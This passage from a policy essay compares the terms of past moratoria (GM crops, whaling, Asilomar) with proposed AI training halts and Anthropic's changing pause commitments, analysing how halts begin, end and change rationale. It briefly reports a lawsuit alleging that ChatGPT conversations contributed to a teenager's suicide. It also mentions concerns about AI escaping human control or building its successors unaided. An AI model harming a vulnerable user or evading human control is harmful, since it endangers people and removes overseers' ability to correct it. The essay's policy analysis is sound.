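Anderson then estimated what the ban had cost. He compared income per hectare, after variable costs such as seed and chemicals, from the state's usual canola and from a GM variety. If the GM crop yielded 10 per cent more but sold for about 5 per cent less, farmers who switched would gain 38 dollars per hectare, or 113 dollars if it yielded 20 per cent more. Only some farmers would switch, since GM varieties made up no more than about a fifth of the canola in the states that allowed them. He put the total loss at up to 33 million dollars between 2004 and 2018, and at least another 5 million if the ban lasted until 2025.

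The larger sum is 2.2 million dollars a year, about 1 per cent of the state's canola exports. Anderson argued that the real cost was higher, because the ban discouraged research and would shut out future GM varieties of more important crops such as wheat. Still, the case for repeal rested at least as much on the ban's lack of benefit as on the size of the loss.

He found an exception on Kangaroo Island, where farmers sell grain to Japanese buyers who pay a high price and accept no GM material. The farmers said they could keep this market only if the island stayed GM-free. Keeping the ban there would reduce the gains from repeal by less than 2 per cent.

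Paull (2019), in *A Review of the Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, objected that Anderson had been a vocal advocate of GM crops for two decades and was therefore not independent. He also noted that 168 of the 216 public submissions had supported the ban. Anderson had set aside 150 of the submissions as near-identical copies of a campaign letter, most of them from other states. Of the remaining 66, 39 supported lifting the ban completely, including those from organisations that represented most of the state's farmers. Neither count shows whether South Australian wheat sells for more. Anderson's record is a good reason to check his work, but other people had made the price comparison, and it was already public.

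A better complaint is that he applied his remit unevenly. He excluded fears about health and the environment from the review, as his instructions required, but listed lower use of farm chemicals among the uncounted benefits of repeal.

The minister, Tim Whetstone, said the review "comprehensively debunks many of the myths" of the previous government (InDaily, 2019). In August 2019 the government announced that mainland farmers could plant GM crops the next season (Lab Online, *SA set to lift ban on GM crops*, 2019). Kangaroo Island would keep its ban because of its Japanese customers (ISAAA, *Mainland South Australia to Lift GMO Ban*, 2019). The upper house of the state parliament blocked the first attempt to lift the mainland ban. In 2020 Parliament passed a law with Labor's support that ended the mainland ban but let local councils apply to stay GM-free on trade grounds. Several councils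 applied, and the minister rejected all the applications.

The closed list made the ban easier to challenge. When a government may defend a ban only on commercial grounds, critics can ask for the sales figures, and the government cannot reply that people dislike genetic engineering, as Swiss lawmakers could. But the list could not force the government to act on the evidence. The advisory committee had said in 2007 much of what Anderson said in 2019, but voters had to replace the government before the ban was lifted. The list also did not stop people from supporting the ban for other reasons. In the campaign letter, supporters raised chemical residues and environmental harm alongside the permitted argument about farm income.

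### Tasmania's different answer

Tasmania kept its ban under the same national law. It reviewed the ban in 2013 and decided to continue it, although its government estimated in an impact statement that an extension to 2019 would have a net cost of 1.5 million dollars. About 70 per cent of that was the state's cost of running the ban. In 2019, as South Australia was preparing to lift its ban, Tasmania extended its own until 2029.

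Tasmania's government says that GM-free status supports the island's reputation for clean, high-quality food. The law allows this reason because it concerns marketing, but it is much harder to test than a claim about the price of canola. A reputation covers everything a place sells, so a government can believe in its value for a long time without being able to measure it. Even in South Australia, 52.6 per cent of the 4,341 people who answered a government survey thought lifting the ban would hurt the reputation of the state's farming and food.

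An island can also keep GM crops out more easily than a mainland state can, and Anderson accepted a similar argument for Kangaroo Island. Tasmania's decision may therefore be reasonable. But it shows that a closed list does not guarantee an end to a ban, because a broad enough permitted reason can keep a ban in force as long as an open-ended list can.

### What the three had in common

| | Recombinant DNA | US funding pause | South Australia, mainland |
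|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Not in writing, but the organisers kept the meeting to laboratory hazards | None | Yes, trade and markets only |
| Named deliverable | An international meeting, and guidelines from the NIH | A risk assessment, a board's advice and a new policy | None with a date; time to assess the risk to markets |
| Who had to act to keep the ban | Researchers, who had to go on holding off | Nobody | The government, before each end date |
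| How long it lasted | 7 months | 3 years and 2 months | About 17 years |

The shortest pause was also the hardest to maintain, because any laboratory could have broken it. The two pauses with named deliverables ended much sooner than the South Australian ban, which had none. That fits the idea that a specific task helps a moratorium end, but the Swiss ban continued after its own named task, the research programme NRP 59, was finished. The South Australian ban had the clearest closed list and lasted the longest. None of the four features separates the moratoria that ended from those that didn't.

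The rules for lifting the bans explain the difference better. In all three cases, the people who could end the ban wanted the activity to resume, and no minority could stop them for long. At Asilomar the voters were the researchers. The NIH needed no vote, and the South Australian government needed an ordinary majority in Parliament. At the IWC, a blocking minority kept the whaling ban in force even after a majority declared it unnecessary in 2006.

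The biologists at Asilomar and the agency that funds virus research ended two of the three pauses, and both had a professional interest in doing so. That interest kept new objections, good or bad, from prolonging the pauses. If Science for the People had been right that the public should decide, the rule that ended the Asilomar pause so quickly would have been a fault.

### How often moratoria end as promised

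Nobody seems to have counted how many moratoria end once their stated condition is met, so there is no reliable rate to compare these cases with. Famous examples are a poor substitute. People write about the whaling moratorium because it has lasted so long and caused so much anger, and about Asilomar because scientists came to regard it as a model. A ban that ended on schedule after a dull report probably left few other records.

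The bias can be large. Suppose that out of 100 moratoria, 90 end as planned and 10 are kept in force for new reasons. If those 10 are each nine times as likely to become well known, they will make up half of the well-known cases, though they are only a tenth of all the moratoria. Searching specifically for bans that ended can bias the sample the other way.

The Australian GM bans make a slightly better sample, because they include every state and territory that adopted one under the same law at about the same time. According to Anderson, New South Wales, Victoria, Western Australia, South Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory all had moratoria by 2004. New South Wales and Victoria allowed GM canola in 2008, and Western Australia did so in 2009, each after an independent review. South Australia followed in 2020. Tasmania kept its ban, and the Capital Territory still had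 one when Anderson wrote. So four of the six ended at least in part, after about four to seventeen years. Six is still a small sample, and the states were watching one another. Farmers elsewhere had kept GM and non-GM grain apart for ten years, and without that record Anderson could not have shown that it was possible.

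## What AI halt proposals say must happen before a halt ends

No government has adopted a general halt on AI training, so there are no votes or resolutions that could show the reasons for a halt changing. But there are several proposals, and their terms for ending a halt determine which reasons would count as new if it continued after its original purpose was met.

### How a capability trigger works

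A *capability trigger* is a defined level of AI ability at which a halt on training begins. For example, a law might set that level at the ability to do most AI research unaided. Officials could test every new model on 100 research projects that would each take a skilled person a week. Once a model completed more than half without help, every company would have to stop training more capable models.

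Lawmakers might pick AI research because a model that is good at it can help build its successor, which could then build a better one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a higher level, the "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it.

Chance could decide whether such a test triggers the halt, because a model that succeeds at half of all such projects would typically score about five above or below 50 in a sample of 100.

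Timing is a bigger problem, because officials can test a model only after a company has trained it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Their proposed agreement limits the amount of computation used in training instead.

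A trigger also determines only when a halt begins. The RMP's threshold determines both when a halt begins and when it ends, because whaling can resume once a stock recovers. A model doesn't lose its abilities during a pause, so lawmakers need a separate condition for ending the pause.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the proposal closest to this example. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a pause that begins when AI safety institutes find that the risks of AI, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. Time's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains that many people found an immediate pause politically unpalatable, since the most dangerous systems might be a long way off. But a breakthrough could bring them within months, so the treaty's sponsors wanted rules in place beforehand. The institutes could presumably end such a pause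 by finding that the risks had become acceptable again. That finding would depend on how much danger people are willing to tolerate as well as on technical evidence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement calls for an immediate ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would remain until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

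The public can withhold its buy-in for any reason. The Statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, and extinction. If scientists had agreed by 2040 that superintelligence was safe, but the public still withheld its buy-in because of jobs or human dignity, the original condition would remain unmet, and keeping the ban would not be rationale drift.

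This openness seems deliberate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the sponsors complain that companies are pursuing the technology without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent", so they evidently value consent for its own sake. One signatory said in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

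Nobody knows what would count as public buy-in. The sponsors' polling found that 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. The polling measured support for the ban but not what would persuade people to end it. Somebody would have to choose the question, the countries to poll and the share of yes answers needed, and the losing side could dispute each choice.

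The scientific condition has a similar gap because the Statement names nobody to declare a consensus. The IWC had a Scientific Committee that could report unanimously that its work was done. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If that share fell to 10 per cent, developers could point to the nine experts in ten who thought the danger smaller, and opponents could reply that people would not board an aircraft if a tenth of its engineers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

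The words "will be done safely" also cover more than the safety of the method, so scientists applying the Statement would have to judge the developers as well. A demand for inspectors would therefore be part of the original condition, whereas for whaling it was added later.

### PauseAI's pause

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The pause would last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

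The last of these tests would work as a general ban, though it resembles a capability trigger. Developers passed GPT-4's level long ago, so the pause would begin as soon as governments adopted it. The same is true of any capability threshold below what companies can already build.

Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency would approve large training runs only if their safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI gives no voting rule for the agency. If the agency failed to decide, the run could not start. Unlike the IWC's scientists, who could only advise, the agency would both judge the evidence and decide whether training could resume.

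PauseAI called the pause "temporary" in a version dated February 2025. In the 2024 version, the group warned that aligning AI with human intentions may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. That warning was franker than Britain's 1981 assurance that it did not want a permanent ban on whaling. If the pause never ended because the safety problem remained unsolved, it would still be in force for its original reason.

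PauseAI would also require democratic control, even of AI that developers could build safely, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control. Scientists can't settle whether control is democratic enough, so many later objections could fall under this condition. In *Pause World*, an essay in favour of a pause, Elmore expects the main question to change from how much people can build to how much they should. On that view, changing the debate is one purpose of a pause.

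### The draft treaty from MIRI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a full treaty. Governments would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so this treaty too would impose a general ban as soon as it came into force.

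Limiting computation is an imperfect way to limit capability. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit would produce abilities that once took 81 times as much computation. Their proposed treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and let its expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, propose changes to the limits.

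The draft contains one true capability trigger. If officials monitoring a permitted run see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The United States or China could veto the agency's decisions to start or end the pause.

For the main ban, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting conditions in the paper that accompanies the treaty. These may include:

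- a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success;
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Scher and colleagues write that world leaders "may also wish to stipulate" progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability before a halt ends. They give two reasons. First, even if scientists solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want years to deal with these other problems. Second, people who do not worry about misaligned AI might support a halt on other grounds, which would create the kind of coalition Sunstein described.

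None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles on revision and duration. The treaty would last indefinitely. A conference would review it every three years but, like the review in paragraph 10(e), would not have to change anything. If governments wrote unemployment into the treaty before signing it, they could later keep the ban for that reason without relying on a new ground. If they left it in the commentary, people would probably argue about what the signatories had intended, as they still do about the 1982 speeches in Brighton.

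The treaty's Executive Council could end the ban only by consensus. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could keep the ban in force by refusing to lift it. Each new member would also have a veto. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to lift the ban, the chance of consensus would be 64 per cent with two members and 33 per cent with five. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be hard to lift because this protects the limits from short-term pressure.

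Emergency changes have a different default. The agency's head can change the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Inaction would therefore keep the original ban in place and end the emergency change.

Leaving the treaty would not free a country from the ban, whereas leaving the whaling convention freed Japan to hunt whales commercially. A departing government would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could still take action against it, including military action as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

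### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It would not stop anyone from training a model in an existing one. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would take effect on enactment, whatever AI could do by then, so it is a general ban on construction. It would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

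- federal officials approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of affected communities.

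One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress could therefore pass everything on the list but omit the sentence ending the moratorium, keeping the ban without giving a reason. A later Congress could also repeal the ban by ordinary legislation without meeting any of the conditions. The list has political force but would not bind future lawmakers.

The sponsors stated several purposes from the start. They call the bill a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, where Sanders also objects to a few billionaires making decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) adds concerns about surveillance and sexual deepfakes.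 The bill quotes both warnings of human extinction and the Statement on Superintelligence.

Supporters who defended this moratorium by citing jobs or electricity bills would be relying on its original terms. Opponents would have more reason to complain that those terms are too demanding, since no law can fully ensure that AI displaces no workers. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

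### Amodei's waiting period and power to block

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The essay outlines legislation to slow development instead.

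One proposal, quoted by Lifland, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During the wait, a company could not use the new model to improve future ones, but it could continue training. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

This is a fixed delay triggered by advances in capability. It does not halt training, and it ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned. Because no condition has to be met before the delay ends, it can't outlast one. However, Amodei would let a qualified agency increase the period "substantially", and the passage proposing this gives no grounds for an extension and no upper limit. If officials repeatedly extended the delay, their reasons for it could change.

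Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

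Amodei's outline, as quoted by Lifland, would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The condition for ending such a block is technical, since the developer has to improve safety enough to match the model's abilities. Amodei would also let the government block training or release where the risk to the public was unacceptable, through a defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, because people are poor at assessing these risks.

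In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow more time for public debate. Amodei presents this debate as a good use of the time, not as something that must finish before development speeds up again. The Statement's signatories, by contrast, would make public agreement a condition.

### The terms side by side

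| Proposal | What starts it | What ends it | Who judges, and by what majority | If nobody decides | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Adoption | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | The ban continues | Open |
| PauseAI | Adoption | Proof of safety, and democratic control | An international agency; no majority given | The pause continues | Two named, one of them broad |
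| MIRI draft treaty | Entry into force | An amendment; suggested conditions are outside the articles | The Executive Council, by consensus | The ban continues | Open |
| Data-centre bill | Enactment | Laws meeting a list of conditions, one of which ends the ban | Congress, by ordinary legislation | The ban continues | A long list, but not a closed one |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days passing | Nobody, unless an agency extends it | The wait ends | None needed; open for extensions |
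| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model reaching a threshold without matching safety | Better safety and security | The government; details left to legislation | Left to legislation | Safety and security |

The Statement, PauseAI's proposal and the MIRI treaty are general bans on developing or training the most advanced AI, and the data-centre bill is a general ban on construction. Only the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Amodei's thresholds and MIRI's pause orders for individual runs would require a finding about a model's abilities or risks before a halt begins.

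Other recent plans avoid a halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified capability level. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies use a smaller share of their computing power to make models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

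### Open and closed conditions

A purely technical condition is the most exposed to rationale drift in the strict sense. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". Suppose governments made this the only condition of a treaty and appointed a panel of scientists to judge it. If the panel reported success and governments kept the ban because of unemployment, they would be relying on a new reason. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the same governments could say that the public had not yet agreed, which was an original condition.

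The ban and the objection to lifting it would be the same in both cases. Open wording prevents drift mostly by definition, and it gives developers little idea of what they must do. The makers of BST had a similar complaint. A technical condition at least gives researchers a definite task.

Lawmakers could go further and adopt a closed list of grounds, so that no other objection could keep a halt in force. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic comes close. Under the draft, which Politico obtained, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials could not block a model merely because people found it degrading. In June, Anthropic had already published separate policy frameworks on blocking risky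 models and on protecting workers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

A closed list in federal law would not necessarily bind American states. Amodei wants federal safety rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A state might then restrict AI on grounds that Congress had left out. By contrast, Australia's gene technology law let states ban an approved crop only to protect trade and markets. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a draft closer to the Australian approach. It would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

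## Whether a capability-triggered AI halt could shift to broader objections

A halt with a purely technical condition would probably attract supporters who cared little about that condition. Many of them would have other objections to AI, and most of those objections would remain after scientists had found a system safe.

### Objections that a safety finding would not answer

Job loss is the clearest example of an objection that proof of safety would not resolve. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to run up and down his motorway all day and night. Proof that the trucks were safe would put him out of work sooner.

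Better control could also concentrate power further, because the owner of an obedient and very capable system could do more with it. Clearer Thinking includes this among sixteen public concerns about AI, along with people handing more and more decisions to machines.

Pope Leo XIV objects on the ground of human dignity in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026 (National Catholic Register, *Full Text of 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, 2026). He warns of "new forms of dehumanisation" (quoted in LaPresse, 2026). Crux reports that he criticises a logic of efficiency that treats people as a means to an end or as something to be improved, and no laboratory test could show that people had stopped thinking this way.

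Other objections concern particular harms. Data centres, which use a lot of electricity, became an issue in major American political races in 2026. In 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, which they blamed partly on his conversations with ChatGPT. A panel appointed to judge whether humans can control AI would probably not examine risks to children unless its instructions covered them.

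In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worried that people might create a vast number of suffering minds before they understood what they had done. A system could obey every instruction and still suffer, so evidence that humans could control it would not address this worry.

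A few writers would object to superintelligence even if it were controllable. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed in *We Need a Butlerian Jihad Against AI* (2021) that people treat AI research like the creation of human-animal hybrids, as something wrong in itself. Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that genetic engineering and advanced robotics would drain human life of meaning even if they worked as promised. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any AI rebelling, because institutions no longer needed people, though it does not reject the technology outright.

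### What the polls show

Ortutay and Sanders report that in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of American adults, 64 per cent called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about the same share said this about protecting American workers. At least six in ten must therefore have given both answers. But someone who wants the government to protect workers may be content with retraining or income support rather than a halt.

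In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until somebody had proved it safe, and 73 per cent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37 per cent therefore supported both, although these are different policies. The figures seem to measure unease better than support for any particular rule. Half the respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, so a favourable safety report might not reassure them.

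The same survey asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute reports that the highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Only the risk of extinction is clearly something a safety panel would examine. However, the institute chose the list, so respondents could not rate reasons it left out.

The Pew Research Center (2025) avoided this problem by surveying about 5,000 adults and letting them describe AI's risks in their own words. Among people who thought the risks were high, the most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll worried about jobs and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

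Other objections clearly have enough support to sustain a halt politically. But none of these results shows how many people would change their minds if a trusted panel found the next generation of models safe.

### A vote to resume training

Suppose that sixty governments adopt a halt with a capability trigger, and that events unfold as follows.

1. The governments agree that companies must stop training more capable models once any model can complete more than half of a fixed set of AI research projects without help. The treaty gives one reason, that people might lose control of such systems. Training may resume once a technical panel has accepted a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, and the governments have voted to resume.
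2. A model passes the threshold, and the halt begins.
3. Three years later, developers submit a safety case for the next generation of models. **An added condition could enter here** if governments told the panel to assess unemployment as well.
4. The panel accepts the safety case. **An added condition could also enter here** if governments postponed their vote until a wider package was ready, as the IWC did with the RMS.
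5. The governments vote, with 34 in favour of resuming and 26 against. **They could add conditions here too**, by naming new requirements when they explain their votes.

Of the 26 opponents of lifting the halt, six doubt the safety case, eight fear unemployment, seven fear the concentration of power, and five object on grounds of human dignity or the possible suffering of AI systems. Whether the halt continues depends on the rule for lifting it.

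| Rule | Votes needed | Votes cast that way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters to lift | 45 to resume | 34 | The halt continues |
| Simple majority to lift | 31 to resume | 34 | The halt ends |
| Expiry unless a simple majority renews | 31 to renew | 26 | The halt ends |

Under the three-quarters rule, sixteen votes are enough to keep the halt in place. Only six governments still doubt that the systems are safe, so the halt now depends on the other twenty. If those governments did not give their reasons when they adopted the treaty, relying on their votes is rationale drift.

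If developers agreed to pay into an employment fund and all eight governments worried about jobs switched sides, there would be 42 votes to end the halt, still three short. Negotiators would also have to win over three of the governments worried about power or dignity. Each of those could hold out for more, knowing that its vote was needed.

The simple-majority and expiry rules give the same result here, but they would not if the vote were tied. With 30 governments on each side, a motion to resume would fail under the simple-majority rule, so the halt would continue. Under the expiry rule, the same 30-30 split would defeat a motion to renew, so the halt would end. The results would differ in the same way if leaders never held a vote.

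Some added conditions would serve the treaty's original purpose. If a safety case assumes that the developer constantly monitors its models, for example, a demand for inspectors is reasonable. The six doubters might also be right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for a "strong argument" that risks are contained instead of a fixed list of controls, which the company found too rigid. The company acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A panel applying such a standard would need a lot of judgement, and other experts could reasonably disagree with it.

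### Why a halt might end before its reasons changed

All of this assumes that a halt would last long enough for its reasons to change. Governments under commercial or military pressure might end it well before then, perhaps before anyone had shown that the systems were safe.

Few governments gave up much income by keeping the whaling ban. AI companies and their investors would have far more to gain from ending a halt, and could spend heavily on lobbying. Investors don't always punish delay, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent after it announced the delay to its next model on 30 November. But that delay was short and under the company's control, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react to an open-ended ban.

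Military rivalry would probably matter more. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. A government that suspected a rival of training models in secret would have a strong reason to vote to resume, whatever it thought about jobs. In the example, resuming requires 45 votes, so eleven of the 26 opponents would have to switch sides.

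Dissatisfied governments could also leave the treaty. When Japan left the IWC and resumed commercial whaling, the remaining members could keep the ban and lose little by it. If a country with large data centres left an AI treaty, the members that stayed would fall behind it, and some would probably leave too. A treaty that used force against countries that left, as the MIRI draft would allow, might prevent such departures, but it would also remove one of the main checks on a halt that no longer served its purpose.

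These are good reasons to doubt that a halt would last, but also to doubt that governments would adopt one at all. A halt would exist only if its supporters had already overcome the same commercial and military pressures, perhaps after a disaster that made many people afraid of AI. Such a halt might last longer than one would expect from today's politics.

### How Anthropic's pause terms changed

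The best-documented change to the terms of an AI pause made a pause less likely. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023.

| Version | Terms on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if the required safety measures cannot keep up with the models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, with more flexible tests of what a model can do |
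| 2.2, May 2025 | Keep that commitment, but stop requiring the current security level to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | State that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Keep the conditional promises, and narrow the threshold for automated AI research |

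According to PC Gamer, the system of safety levels in Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

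Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in version 3.0. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, contains two promises to delay. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant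 lead, so a competitor could end that duty to delay by catching up, even if Anthropic's model were no safer. Unlike the whaling ban, which outlasted the work on its stated condition, this pause could end before its condition was met.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did break them, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The insider is right about the wording, but a commitment that a company can withdraw when competition gets difficult offers little protection, because that is when people would most want to rely on it.

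Events in November 2026 tested the current terms. One of Anthropic's thresholds, similar to the trigger in the example, concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if, among other things, AI capabilities advanced as far in one year as they otherwise would have in two. For example, if developers normally increased the effective computation behind their models ninefold each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in one year, equal to two years of ninefold growth.

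*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In an August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

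Outsiders could not easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The threshold had also changed in July, and since then it has not counted as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The new rule may be a sensible way to identify runaway progress, but the change shows that the conditions for starting a halt can be as open to revision as those for ending one.

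Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to halt, because the promises to delay also depend on its competitors. The company still postponed training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that this would allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that training produces. According to Nolan, the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it is moving more than 100 additional staff from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic set the condition for the delay and will judge whether it has been met, so a minority of outsiders cannot prolong it.

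Anthropic's changes are weak evidence about a treaty. Its board can rewrite the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, whereas ending a treaty's halt might take the votes of 45 governments. The changes do show how a developer responds to competition when no rule binds its rivals.

### Whether developers would still look for safety evidence

Developers who expect governments to keep a halt for new reasons have less to gain from proving that their systems are safe. Suppose resuming training is worth $10 billion to a company, a safety case costs $2 billion to prepare, and the panel has a 60 per cent chance of accepting it. If acceptance guaranteed resumption, the expected gain would be $6 billion. If governments then had only a 30 per cent chance of voting to resume, the expected gain would fall to $1.8 billion, less than the cost of the safety case. The company would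 do better to spend the money on lobbying or on moving to a country outside the treaty.

A halt meant to encourage safety research could discourage it if researchers expected governments to ignore their results. Hammond resigned over a similar problem in 1993.

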